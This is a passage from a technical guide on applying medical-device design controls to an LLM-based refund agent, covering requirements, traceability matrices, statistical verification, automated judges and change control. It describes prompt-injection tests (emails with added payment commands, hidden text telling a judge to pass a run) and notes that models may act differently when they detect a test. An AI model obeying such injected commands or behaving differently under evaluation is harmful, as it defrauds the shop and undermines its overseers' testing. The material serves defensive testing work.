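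R1 addresses the hazard that the shop pays out money it doesn't owe. The developer has to define "approval" as a record that an employee creates in the staff system under their own login, because if a message in the agent's inbox counted as approval, a customer could write one. Testing R1 then doesn't involve the language model. The tester requests $201 from the payment system, then $180 twice on the same order, then sends two requests at the same instant, and checks what the system pays.

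R2 addresses prompt injection, the hazard that scored highest in the FMEA. This requirement is harder to test because "solely because" refers to the model's reason for acting, and a tester can see only the action. Asking the agent for its reason only produces more text from the same model. Testing is also harder because almost every email the agent reads demands a refund. The returns policy allows the agent to consider a customer's statement that the kettle arrived cracked as evidence, but no email has the authority to approve a payment, even if it says the manager has approved it.

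The developer can avoid this problem by comparing runs. The tester takes an email about a claim, makes a copy that differs only in an added command to pay, and runs the agent on both. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends tests that check a relation between runs, because an agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time without any change to the software. The testable form of R2 is that adding the command must not turn a refusal or a handover into a request to pay. The agent may still hand a suspicious email to staff. Testing can't prove that the command never has this effect, so the developer also sets a limit on how often it may, such as in fewer than 1% of pairs.

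Code can take over part of R2. The payment system can check the shop's records to confirm that an order exists, is less than 90 days old and hasn't already had a refund. But the records can't show whether a kettle arrived broken, so the shop still depends on the model's judgement for claims of damage.

### Making "escalate when appropriate" testable

The requirement "Act helpfully" specifies no condition, trigger or outcome, so two testers could read the same trajectory and disagree, one seeing a generous refund and the other a breach of policy. "Escalate when appropriate" names a visible action but leaves the model to decide when to take it. Mirto and colleagues give the example of a hospital triage agent, which can fail by suppressing alerts that a clinician needed to see or by raising so many that supervision stops working. More formal language helps only to a degree. *Towards a Science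 of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes ordinary language as expressive but ambiguous, and formal specifications as precise but hard to write for open-ended tasks.

The simplest solution is to narrow the agent's use to cases that need little judgement, such as orders the warehouse has logged as returned, but the shop then loses much of what it wanted the agent for.

Another option is to move the rule into code. A program around the agent could send staff every claim above $200, every order from a trade account and every customer's third claim in a year. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) recommends that, before giving a step to a model, the developer first check whether fixed rules are enough, or whether a model could help write ordinary code for it at design time. This works only for conditions that code can calculate, which excludes conditions such as "the customer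 may have been hurt".

For such cases the developer can state a tolerated failure rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests pass marks of this kind, such as success in 95% of runs. Two employees could go through past emails and mark the ones that staff should have seen, and the requirement could be that the agent hands over at least 98% of those. Somebody then has to take responsibility for the other 2%. If the two employees disagree about one email in ten, the developer can't meaningfully measure whether the agent meets the 98% requirement.

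Failure rates are better suited to accidents than to attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the agent obeys an injected command in 4 of 1,000 trials, well within the 1% limit. If attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends 500 emails containing such a command has a more than 85% chance of triggering at least one request to pay. The shop needs R1 and its daily ceiling on refunds to limit the cost.

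The developer can also define acceptable trajectories. For example, the agent must look up the order before requesting a payment, must not request a payment after handing over the case, and must not confirm a refund until the payment system reports success. It can otherwise take steps in any order. Mirto and colleagues favour describing acceptable variation because developers can't expect an agent to repeat itself exactly. A program can check these rules on every logged run, but an agent can follow all of them and still refuse a valid claim.

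The choice between these options should depend on what happens when the model is wrong. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* sorts steps by whether their effects are reversible and whether the result is easy to check. If a step is irreversible but its result is easy to check, the paper recommends a strict check beforehand, which suits refunds. If a step is irreversible and its result is hard to check, it recommends human approval or no model at all.

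### Requirements that developers discover by building

In practice, developers of agents often revise their requirements after they start building. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States. It found that teams decide roughly what they need, build an agent, watch what it does and then revise the requirements. Over several rounds, the requirements become criteria for evaluating the agent's behaviour. The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, and the study did not measure whether this approach produces better agents.

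Design controls partly allow for this. The FDA accepts that a company may build a quick prototype before it writes requirements, and that testing will almost inevitably change some of them. But it regards extensive rework of the requirements as a sign that they lacked detail or that the company put too few resources into them.

The greater danger is that a team adjusts a requirement to fit the agent it has. If the agent decides 93% of claims correctly, the team may be tempted to set the requirement at 90% after seeing that result. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* warns that a check loses its independence if a model can change the criteria for judging its own work, and the same is true of a team under pressure to launch. A developer can learn from early runs, but should fix the pass marks before the final tests and record who approved any later change.

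Researchers have given this stage little attention. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that requirements accounted for the smallest share of contributions and testing for the largest.

### The traceability matrix

A traceability matrix records which requirement addresses each hazard, which part of the design meets that requirement, and which test checks it. The example below is for the refund agent and uses invented test results. A dash marks a missing link.

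| Hazard | Requirement | Design element | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop overpays on an order | R1: No more than $200 in refunds per order without an employee's approval | Limit in the payment system | Request $201; request $180 twice; send two requests at once | Pass |
| Agent obeys a command in an email | R2: An added command leads to a request to pay in under 1% of pairs | Prompt; records check in the payment system | 1,000 pairs of emails, with and without the command | Pass: 4 pairs |
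| Lookup returns a customer with the same name | R3: No reply contains an address from the shop's records | Lookup tool that omits addresses | Inspect the tool's output for 200 accounts with shared names | Pass |
| Time-out leads to a second refund | R4: No new refund on an order until the result of the last one is known | Lock in the payment system | Cut the connection just after a payment | Pass |
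| Agent misreads the returns policy | R5: Decisions match those of staff on at least 97% of claims | Prompt; text of the policy | 400 past claims | Fail: 371 match |
| Email reader loses a photo | R6: A case with an unreadable attachment goes to staff | Check in the email reader | — | — |
| Staff approve cases unread | R7: The agent hands over at most 15% of cases | Prompt | 600 past emails | Pass: 71 handed over |
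| Agent says damaged goods are safe to use | — | — | — | — |
| — | — | Tool that changes delivery addresses | — | — |

The developer reads from left to right to check that every hazard has been dealt with. The lost photo has a requirement and a design element but no test, so nobody knows whether the check works. The advice about damaged goods has no requirement. Permission settings can't separate safe advice from dangerous advice, so the requirement might be for the agent to answer such questions with a fixed text telling the customer to stop using the product, and then hand over the case. The model still has to recognise the question, so the requirement also needs a behavioural test.

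Reading from right to left, the developer checks why each thing is there. The tool that changes delivery addresses meets no requirement, and the intended use excludes changes to accounts. Perhaps a programmer added it for a demonstration, but the developer should remove it. NASA asks for links in both directions so that its engineers design and test everything the requirements call for and build nothing else. The developer can also trace a failed test backwards. The 29 mismatched claims under R5 lead back to a misread policy, and the shop can then check how many were wrong refusals.

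The matrix also reveals conflicts between requirements. The agent could satisfy R2 and R6 more easily by handing more cases to staff, but R7 limits how many it can hand over. The FDA requires a procedure for resolving such conflicts.

A complete row doesn't prove safety. R7 passed, but the hazard was that staff would approve cases without reading them, and a limit on handovers is only an indirect way to prevent that. The shop would have to watch its employees at work to find out whether they read the cases. The FDA describes a device maker that claimed to meet a shock and vibration standard, but a reviewer found that the standard contained a test method and no pass mark.

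### Where the links end in a language model

The link from R1 ends at a few lines of code in the payment system, which a reviewer can read. For R2, no line of code makes the model ignore a command in an email, because that behavior comes from training. If the shop's developer uses another company's model, they may not have access to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. R2's link therefore has to end at something the developer controls, such as a prompt, a permission, a filter or a set of tests.

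A sentence in the prompt shows only that the developer asked for the behaviour. To find out whether it has any effect, the developer can delete it and rerun the email pairs. If the agent still fails on about 4 pairs in 1,000, the sentence probably contributes little and the matrix overstates its effect. A permission doesn't make the model follow R2, but it limits the damage when the model fails. A filter that removes hidden text stops some attacks but misses any written in visible text. A test set shows how the agent behaved on particular emails and isn't part of the design.

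For this reason, a reviewer should check most carefully the rows where the design column lists only a prompt. R2 also relies on the records check in the payment system, but R7 relies only on the prompt, which is tolerable only because excess handovers mostly waste staff time.

Tracing a failure to its cause is also difficult. Mirto and colleagues point out that a failure can spread between an agent's planning, tools and memory and the people around it, so engineers can only partly attribute it to one component. Ge and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's Claude Research, a system in which one agent delegates searches to others. Users complained that it missed easily found information, and the team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor choice of sources or faulty tools. They found the failures after they began recording the steps of each run.

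Developers of agents call this recording "tracing", which is easily confused with traceability. A log connects the steps of one run, whereas traceability connects a requirement to its design and tests. The two are useful together. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) warns that acceptance tests which treat an agent as a black box make it hard to find the internal cause of a failure. A log can show the tester that the refund agent never opened the returns policy, but it won't explain why the agent didn't open it.

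Each link in the matrix also has to name an exact version. Mirto and colleagues note that the wording of prompts and tool descriptions works as an informal contract between the parts of an agent, and that it can change without anyone noticing. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, recommend versioned policies and logs that reveal tampering. The matrix should therefore identify each prompt by its version number and the model used with it. Otherwise, a test result may belong to an earlier version of the agent.

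### What experiments on traceability have found

Mäder and Egyed (2015) report the best-known experiment in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*. They gave 71 people real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with links between the requirements and the code for half of the tasks. With the links, participants worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The effect is large, and the sample is fairly large for this area, where experiments usually involve small numbers of students (Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues, 2019).

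The participants sketched their solutions on paper, so the experiment measured whether they could work out what to change, not whether they could produce working software. The time saved also doesn't account for the work of creating the links. For the refund agent, the finding probably applies to the payment system and the lookup tool, which are ordinary code. Whether it applies to the prompt is much less clear, because a link can take a developer straight to the right sentence, but they still won't know what the model will do when they change it.

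Rempel and Mäder (2017) examined 24 medium to large open-source projects to see whether traceability affects defects. They measured how far the existing links supported four development activities, and for three of the four, more complete links were associated with fewer defects. An earlier summary of this work, in *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015), treats it as evidence that traceability improves software. But the study was observational, and teams that keep careful links may also test more carefully. Defects in open-source programs are also different from hazards that hurt people.

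Requiring traceability doesn't ensure that companies do it well. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined the traceability information in ten submissions from device makers to the FDA. It found nine widespread problems, which made it harder for regulators to assess safety promptly. Links were missing or redundant, and some connected documents at the wrong level of detail. Ten submissions is a small sample, but Cleland-Huang and colleagues report similar problems in seven projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries.

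Cleland-Huang partly blames the regulators. She says they ask for links between almost every pair of documents without giving good reasons, then accept it when makers supply only some of them. Practitioners told her and her colleagues that companies often add the links at the end, for compliance. She suggests focusing on the links between hazards, safety claims and the evidence for them. That would suit agents, because a matrix like the one above doesn't require tracing every behaviour to a line of code.

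Missing links between requirements and tests can also hold up later improvements. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes how researchers from the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden tried to help a large telecommunications company with software quality. The company lacked these links, which made it harder for the researchers to put a solution into practice.

These studies are all about conventional software. They give good reason to expect that traceability links help people change code correctly, and some reason to expect fewer defects. They don't test whether traceability prevents an agent from taking a harmful action. Preventing that depends more on whether the developer thought of the hazard and wrote a good test for it.

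### Recovering missing links with language models

Missing links between requirements and code are becoming more common as developers have AI write more of their code. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* that AI-written code usually comes without links to the requirements or prompts behind it. Coding agents' descriptions of their changes also don't always match what they changed.

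Banerjee and colleagues tested whether language models could recover the links between requirements and code. Earlier tools first search for files that use similar words to the requirement, then ask a model about each file separately. In one example, six files implement a feature that lets a tourist leave feedback on a site they visited, but the earlier approach finds only the two whose wording resembles the requirement. The researchers instead gave a model the whole codebase at once. They also tried a debate in which one model argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides.

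The table gives average results over three sets of software, whose true links were already known.

| Method | Share of true links found | Share of proposed links that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then classify | 42.3% | 43.6% |
| One model, whole codebase | 80.9% | 17.8% |
| Debate | 71.0% | 24.5% |

Reading the whole codebase nearly doubled the number of true links found, but more than four out of five proposed links were wrong. Debate reduced the number of links a person had to review, but sometimes with a large loss of true links. On one of the three sets, it halved the number to review, while the share of true links found fell by 19.3 percentage points.

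These tools can help an engineer who has inherited a large program without records. They are a poor basis for safety evidence unless someone checks every proposed link, because a false link can hide a missing safeguard. For example, an engineer who wrongly believes that a file enforces the $200 limit will not look for the code that should enforce it. Even with perfect checking, the best method would miss about one true link in five, and a behavioural rule such as R2 may not be implemented in any file.

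An agent's developer can avoid most of this work by recording links while designing the agent. Cleland-Huang recommends creating these links during ordinary work, for example by having programmers tag each change request with the code they wrote for it. The refund agent's matrix has nine rows, and whoever adds a spending limit already knows which hazard it addresses.

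## Verifying an agent and recording the evidence

A "Pass" in the traceability matrix is only as reliable as the test behind it. If a colleague doubts a test result for an infusion pump, repeating the test usually shows whether the result was right. An agent's behavior varies too much between runs for this to work, so the developer needs a stricter test procedure and a fuller record.

### From a fixed configuration to a signature

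Clause 7.3.6 of ISO 13485 requires a written verification plan with methods, acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, statistical techniques and a reason for the sample size. BSI's *Verification and validation* (2016), a presentation from the British standards body, reproduces the clause, which leaves the order of work to the maker. For the refund agent, the work could go like this:

1. Fix the configuration. Freeze the model version and its settings, the prompt, the tool descriptions, the returns policy and the payment system's code.
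2. Set the acceptance criteria. Write down what counts as a failure and how many failures in how many runs the requirement allows.
3. Choose the cases. Draw emails from the shop's real traffic, add the hostile ones that the hazard analysis calls for, and keep them from the people who tune the prompt.
4. Run the cases on a copy of the shop's systems and log every trajectory.
5. Judge each run against the criteria.
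6. Record deviations from the plan, such as a crashed server or a skipped case.
7. Have someone outside the project review the failures, the deviations and a sample of the passes.
8. Have a named person accept or reject the result, sign it and date it.

Developers have to set the acceptance criteria before they run the tests. According to the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), a tester can evaluate a result objectively only by comparing it with a predefined expected result. BSI describes a manufacturer that had to show that its process still worked after moving its factory. Its plan called for a sample of 57 and allowed no failures. The manufacturer made 200 units, 4 of them failed, and it declared the process validated because 196 passes was more than 57. An agent's developer could make the same mistake by pointing to 988 successes after 12 of 1,000 runs failed.

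Deviations matter more for agents because a failed run is easy to dismiss as a fluke. If a server crashes during a set of 30 runs, the tester can reasonably repeat all 30 and note why. Repeating only the failed runs understates the failure rate. An agent that fails one run in ten will appear to fail about one in a hundred if the team reruns each failure once and keeps the second result.

The FDA describes self-validation as "extremely difficult" and recommends an independent evaluation where possible, especially for riskier products. A small company can assign this to employees who had no part in the design. The FDA also expects the maker to log, classify, review and resolve the errors it finds before release. When a behavioural rule has a permitted failure rate, the developer can't always resolve an error by eliminating it, but should at least work out what harm each failure would have caused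 and which control outside the model would have limited it.

### What the record has to contain

The FDA wants a later reviewer to be able to confirm independently, from the test records, whether a test passed. The table uses invented entries to show what those records might need to contain for R2, the rule that a command added to an email must not make the agent request a payment.

| Entry | Example for R2 | What a reviewer can do with it |
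|---|---|---|
| Hazard and requirement | Agent obeys a command in an email; R2 | Check that the test addresses the hazard |
| Configuration | Model version and settings, prompt 14, tool descriptions 6, returns policy of 3 March | Rebuild the same agent |
| Acceptance criteria | At most 4 failures in 1,000 pairs, approved on 2 May | Confirm that nobody moved the pass mark afterwards |
| Cases | 1,000 claims that staff refused last year; 40 wordings of the command | Judge whether the emails resemble real ones |
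| Starting state | Copy of the order database | Start a repeat from the same point |
| Trajectories | Every tool call and result, with times | Find out what happened in a disputed run |
| Verdicts | Pass or fail for each pair, and who or what judged it | Overturn a wrong verdict |
| Deviations | 30 runs repeated after the mail server crashed | Decide whether the repeats were fair |
| Approval | Names of tester, reviewer and signatory; dates | Ask the people responsible |

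A reviewer can't challenge a result recorded only as "996 of 1,000 passed." If the record includes the individual runs, the reviewer can check whether the four failures share a cause.

Repeating the whole test should give a similar failure rate, but it probably won't reproduce any particular run. To reproduce one, the tester needs a replay record. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes one that contains the random seed, the documents the agent retrieved, the saved tool outputs or programs that imitate the tools, and any faults the tester introduced. Saved outputs help only while the agent makes the same calls. If it looks up a different customer during the replay, the record has no output to return. A tester who rents a model over the internet may also be unable to set its seed.

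Full records also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Paduraru and colleagues suggest storing identifiers and redacted details instead, but a reviewer can't check whether the agent misread an email that the record omits. The refund agent's developer could replace names and addresses with invented ones before testing and keep everything else.

### Verifying the limit in code

The tester can check R1, the $200 limit on refunds per order, by sending requests directly to the payment system. The most useful test amounts are close to the limit. A request for $200 should go through, and one for $200.01 should go to staff. After a refund of $180, the system should pay another $20 on the same order but not $20.01. It should pay $250 if an employee has created an approval record, and refuse if the only approval is a sentence in an email.

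The FDA also recommends testing with unexpected and invalid inputs, such as a negative amount or an order number that doesn't exist. For most software, it considers tests that cover every possible outcome of each decision in the code to be the minimum. Testing alone usually can't show that software is complete and correct, so a reviewer should also read the code.

Most of these cases need only one run, because the code gives the same answer each time. Two requests sent at the same instant are an exception, because the result depends on which arrives a few thousandths of a second earlier. The tester can send thousands of such pairs, but a lock that makes one request wait for the other is better evidence.

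ISO 13485 requires makers to verify a device while it is connected to any other device it is meant to work with. For R1, the tester could replace the model with a small program that requests refunds of every size, in every order, as fast as possible. If the limit holds in this test, it should hold for whatever a real model requests through the same tool. The tester should also list every other way the agent can give away money, because a tool that issues gift vouchers, for example, would defeat R1's purpose without violating it.

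### Verifying the behavioural rule

R2 allows failures in under 1% of pairs, but a pair can reveal a failure only if the agent would otherwise refuse the email or hand it over. If half of the 1,000 emails were valid claims that the agent would pay anyway, the tester would have only 500 useful pairs.

The agent may also change its decision by chance, so the tester should run each unaltered email twice. If 3 in 1,000 of those repeats change from refusal to payment, most of the 4 failures in the matrix probably happened by chance, not because the agent obeyed the command. The shop could lose money either way, but a filter for hidden text would prevent only the failures caused by the command.

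A clean result also leaves some uncertainty, which the tester can calculate. Let *p* be the true probability of failure in one run, and suppose that the *n* runs are independent. The probability that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

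After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%, or 10 wrong refunds in 10,000 emails if nothing outside the model stops them. An agent with that error rate would still pass all 3,000 runs about one time in twenty. Reducing the bound tenfold takes ten times as many clean runs, and the developer pays for each one.

The same reasoning works when some runs fail, although the arithmetic is longer. For 1,000 independent pairs, the bounds are:

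| Failures in 1,000 pairs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.91% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |

The refund agent's 4 failures therefore meet the 1% limit, but 5 would have exceeded it. A developer who compared only the observed rate with the limit would have accepted 9 failures, even though the true rate could then be almost 1.6%. The plan has to specify which comparison applies, because after the test the team will prefer the lenient one.

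### When the bound doesn't hold

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but an agent's runs often aren't. Mirto and colleagues describe a hypothetical industrial agent that makes 2 unsafe recommendations out of 25. A standard formula puts its true rate of unsafe recommendations between about 2% and 25%, but they warn that even this range is too narrow, because successive actions in one session usually influence each other. The refund agent has the same problem if it keeps notes between customers, since one false note could cause errors in the next fifty decisions.

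Reusing test material also makes runs less independent. In the invented record for R2, 1,000 pairs share 40 wordings of the command, so each wording appears in 25 pairs. If all 4 failures came from one wording, that wording worked in 4 of its 25 pairs, or 16%. The overall rate of 0.4% would then depend mainly on how many ineffective wordings the tester had included.

The bound also applies only to emails like those in the test. The FDA describes statistical testing in which the tester generates large numbers of random cases from a profile of expected, hazardous or malicious use. If the profile doesn't match real use, the test gives a precise result for emails unlike those the agent will receive. For example, if a fifth of real customers attach photos and no test email has one, 3,000 runs without a failure provide no direct evidence about how the agent handles those customers' emails.

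The assumption fails for attackers, because they choose their inputs. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always makes the agent pay. A test of 3,000 random wordings would miss it about three times in four, and the tester would report a bound of 0.1%. A fraudster who finds that wording can succeed with it every time until the payment system's daily ceiling stops the refunds. For attacks, the tester should therefore search for the worst wording instead of estimating an average. If the search finds nothing, the record should state how long it lasted and what the searcher knew about the agent, since a short search by someone with no access to the prompt is weak evidence.

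Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes clean runs weaker evidence about real use, however many runs there are.

### Five mismatches with classical testing

The two requirements illustrate a wider difficulty in testing agents. Mirto and colleagues identify five ways in which agents behave differently from what classical software testing assumes. The examples in the table apply these to the refund agent.

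| Mismatch | Classical assumption | Refund agent | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | One email leads to a refund in one run and a handover in the next | A definition of acceptable variation |
| Decomposition | Tests of the parts and their connections support claims about the whole | Every tool passes its tests, but the agent applies a note about one customer to another | Tests of complete runs |
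| Specification | Requirements state explicit inputs and outputs | "Escalate appropriately" depends on the case | Limits on actions, and realistic scenarios |
| Environment | A stable test setup can stand in for real conditions | Services fail, stock changes and customers argue | Simulation, hostile cases and monitoring in use |
| Temporal | Correctness shown before release lasts | Memory, tools and policies change | Evidence that the developer renews, for example by retesting after a model update |

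*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) attributes inconsistent runs to random generation, vague prompts, tools whose results change, drift in the model and unclear policies for repeated tasks. A tester can remove one of these causes by replacing the live stock system with a fixed file. This makes runs easier to compare, but it also removes conditions in which the agent might fail. The developer needs tests with fixed tools to diagnose failures and tests with live tools to estimate how often they happen.

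Mirto and colleagues also grouped their 262 papers by main subject. Behaviour, such as whether an agent completes its task, is the subject of 105 papers, and 97 of those contribute a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Another 61 papers concern safety, 47 concern interactions among several agents, and 35 concern regulation and evidence for outside reviewers. Only 14 concern whether evidence stays valid over time. Two thirds of all the papers used simulated environments, and about a fifth used real ones.

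The study didn't assess the papers' quality, so these numbers reflect what researchers publish, not how good the methods are. One reviewer chose the papers, and nobody checked a sample of the rejected ones. Part of the pattern also comes from the classification, because the definitions of a behaviour paper and a benchmark overlap. Still, work on time remains the smallest group, or ties for smallest, under almost every alternative count that Mirto and colleagues tried. A developer can find many ways to test whether the refund agent can complete a refund, but much less help in deciding when last spring's test results are no longer valid.

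### Testing the whole trajectory

A tester has to examine an agent's steps as well as the outcome to catch failures in the middle of a run. Mirto and colleagues describe an invented hospital agent that answers a patient who has had surgery. The agent retrieves a kidney test result that is 105 minutes old, although the hospital's limit for medication decisions is 60 minutes. It then classifies the patient's new symptom as routine, drafts advice on changing the medication and doesn't alert staff. The records tool works, the classifier meets its accuracy target and the message reads well, but a check on the age of the data would stop the run before the agent drafts any advice.

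Researchers have tried several parts of this approach. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* mentions two benchmarks, τ-bench and OSWorld, that check the state of the system after a task as well as the agent's final answer. For the refund agent, such a check would find a double refund, but only a test of the trajectory would show that the agent requested a correct refund before looking up the order. Commercial tools already display an agent's steps, but developers rarely turn what they see into automatic tests.

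Paduraru and colleagues propose writing the rules as contracts, which are conditions that a program can check against a log. A step contract applies to one action and can specify, for example, whether a given agent may call the payment tool. A trace contract applies to a whole run or the part completed so far. One example requires a verification step shortly before any action with outside effects. When a run breaks a contract, the program reports the first step where this happened, so an engineer doesn't have to read the whole log.

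They count a broken contract separately from a failed task. If the refund agent pays the right amount without checking the order, it completes the task but breaks the contract. A developer who reports only one number can improve it by letting the other get worse.

Paduraru and colleagues would also use contracts to guide a search for failures. A program makes small changes to a run, such as rewording the email, delaying a tool or inserting a false note into the agent's memory. It scores each change by how intrusive it is and searches for the least intrusive combination that breaks a contract. This suits prompt injection better than random sampling does because it targets weak points. However, the search covers only a list of permitted changes, and a fraudster could use others.

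Fault injection applies the same idea to ordinary breakdowns. The tester makes the payment tool time out or return half an answer or yesterday's data, and watches what the agent does. Paduraru and colleagues would require the agent to detect the fault within a set number of steps and then respond suitably, for instance by retrying or calling in a person. The refund agent can safely retry a payment only if the lock required by R4 works.

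The combined framework is only a proposal, presented without experiments. Fault injection itself is past the proposal stage. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* cites ReliabilityBench, which subjects single agents to infrastructure faults, and two tools, ToolFuzz and ChainFuzzer, which test agents' tools and chains of tools with unusual inputs. Ordinary practice lags behind, with only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects covering security, performance, resilience and similar qualities, and most of those covering security.

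There is no accepted measure of when a set of trajectory tests is large enough. Counting executed lines of code doesn't help, since most of the refund agent's behaviour comes from the model. Developers rely on their own judgement, for example by sampling trajectories or covering the unusual cases they can think of. As a rough substitute for a measure, a developer using design controls can require at least one test for every hazard, every unsafe control action and every way each tool can fail. This doesn't cover all trajectories, but it shows which known dangers haven't been tested.

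### Automated judges

Some verdicts need no judgement. To check R2, a program only has to look in the log for a payment request. Whether a reply implied that a cracked kettle was safe to use is hard for a program to determine. People can judge this, but reading 3,000 replies takes days, so developers often have another language model do it.

Researchers have tested such judges fairly widely. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that model judges could favour an answer because of its length or position. Those judges were comparing conversations, and agreeing with people on which answer is better doesn't establish that a judge will notice one dangerous sentence, or one wrong tool call in a run of forty steps.

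Under FDA guidance, a test tool should be at least equal in quality to the product it helps develop, and the maker should keep evidence that the tool suits its purpose. In separate guidance on software for production and quality systems, the FDA generally treats a program as high-risk if it decides, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable. That guidance doesn't cover test tools for agents, but an automated judge makes a similar decision about an agent.

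The developer can test the judge with replies that people have already marked as failures. If the judge catches 50 out of 50, it could still miss up to 6% of similar failures by the 3/*n* rule. Missed failures also weaken the evidence about the agent. If the judge catches only half of the failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs give an upper bound of 0.2% on the agent's failure rate instead of 0.1%. False alarms are less dangerous because a person can review every run that the judge rejects.

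A judge that reads the customer's email is also open to prompt injection. Hidden text could instruct it to mark the run as a pass, and wording that works on the agent may well work on a judge built on the same model. The developer should use the program for R2. People should check a random sample of the judge's passes on replies about damaged goods, including some from runs with hostile emails.

### Validating the agent in use

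The refund agent could satisfy R1 to R7 and still fail the shop's customers. For example, it might answer every damage claim by asking for the order number, a photo of the crack and a photo of the packaging. Many customers will have thrown the packaging away and will give up. The agent never decides their claims, and its decisions on the rest still match those of staff. No requirement covers customers who stop replying, so no verification test will detect the problem.

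Clause 7.3.7 of ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to record why they chose the units they validate. The manufacturer in BSI's example chose its highest-volume product to represent its range, which BSI marks as an error. A shop would make the same error in choosing test cases if it validated the agent only on its most common kind of email, a polite request about one undamaged item.

The FDA recommends testing at the user's site under a written plan, across the full range of operating conditions and for long enough to expose hidden faults. The shop could begin by having the agent draft decisions while employees keep answering customers. This doesn't affect customers, and it shows where the agent and the staff disagree. It can't show how customers react to the agent, because they never receive its messages.

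The next stage could be a pilot with a few hundred customers and a refund limit of $50. Under the standard, a medical device doesn't count as released while its maker is using it for clinical evaluation, and a pilot could be treated the same way if the shop sets its length and pass marks in advance. The shop would compare pilot customers with those served by employees on how many with valid claims got their money, how long it took and how many gave up. It should also phone some of the customers who stopped writing to ask why, since the log won't show their reasons.

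Validation must also include the employees. The FDA expects testers to evaluate whether users understand the system and respond properly and promptly to its warnings. To test whether staff read the cases the agent hands over, the shop could slip 40 plainly invalid claims into the queue over a month and count how many they approve. If they approve 15, their approval is a weak safeguard, even though the number of handovers met R7.

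A fixed list of questions will miss some failures that an experienced person would notice. Mirto and colleagues cite work in which physicians tried to provoke unsafe answers from medical chatbots, and different models failed on largely different questions. A recent health benchmark penalised only the unsafe answers that clinicians had written down in advance. The FDA's guidance on production software includes unscripted testing, in which testers follow their experience instead of written instructions. An employee who has handled complaints for ten years could spend a week posing as both cheated and dishonest customers, trying to get unfair decisions from the refund agent. The developer should add each new failure to the hazard analysis, write a requirement for it, and then repeat the affected tests.

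## Controlling changes and models bought from other companies

The refund agent's developer recorded 4 failures in 1,000 pairs of emails for R2. That result applies only to the model version, prompt, tool descriptions and returns policy used in the test. If a colleague later edits the prompt, the shop is using an agent that nobody has tested. The edit may be harmless, but the developer can't tell that from the earlier result.

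Medical device makers have a poor record with changes to released software. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* attributes 242 of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of these (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the software was first produced and distributed. Better testing before the first release could have prevented at most the other 50, because the defects behind the 192 didn't exist yet.

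The figure doesn't prove that a change is riskier than a first release, since the FDA didn't report how many changes the makers made without trouble. Most of the recalls also date from before June 1998, when the agency began enforcing its design control requirements.

### What counts as a change

A conventional program changes when a programmer edits its code, but an agent can also change in other ways, some of which don't involve its developer.

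| Part of the agent | Example of a change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or settings | The supplier replaces the model | Any decision the model makes may differ |
| Prompt | The shop asks for shorter replies | The agent stops asking for evidence it needs |
| Tools | A programmer adds gift vouchers | Money can leave outside the $200 limit |
| Permissions | The shop raises the limit to $500 for December | Each wrong refund can cost more |
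| Memory | The agent starts keeping notes on customers | One false note affects later decisions |
| Data sources | The shop rewrites its returns policy | The agent applies new rules to old orders |

For medical devices built on generative AI, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* adds the guardrails around the model and the logic that coordinates its steps. RegDesk, summarising the FDA's software guidance, notes that even a minor change can significantly affect safety, so the maker has to analyse more than the part that changed.

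The shop's order database changes with every sale, and nobody can retest the agent that often. The developer therefore has to separate the configuration, whose changes go through the full procedure, from the inputs, which the tests should already cover. Orders are inputs, but the returns policy is part of the configuration because it determines the right answer to every claim. For the agent's memory, the developer could fix the format and maximum length of the notes and treat their content as input, but would then have to test the agent with a full memory that includes some false notes.

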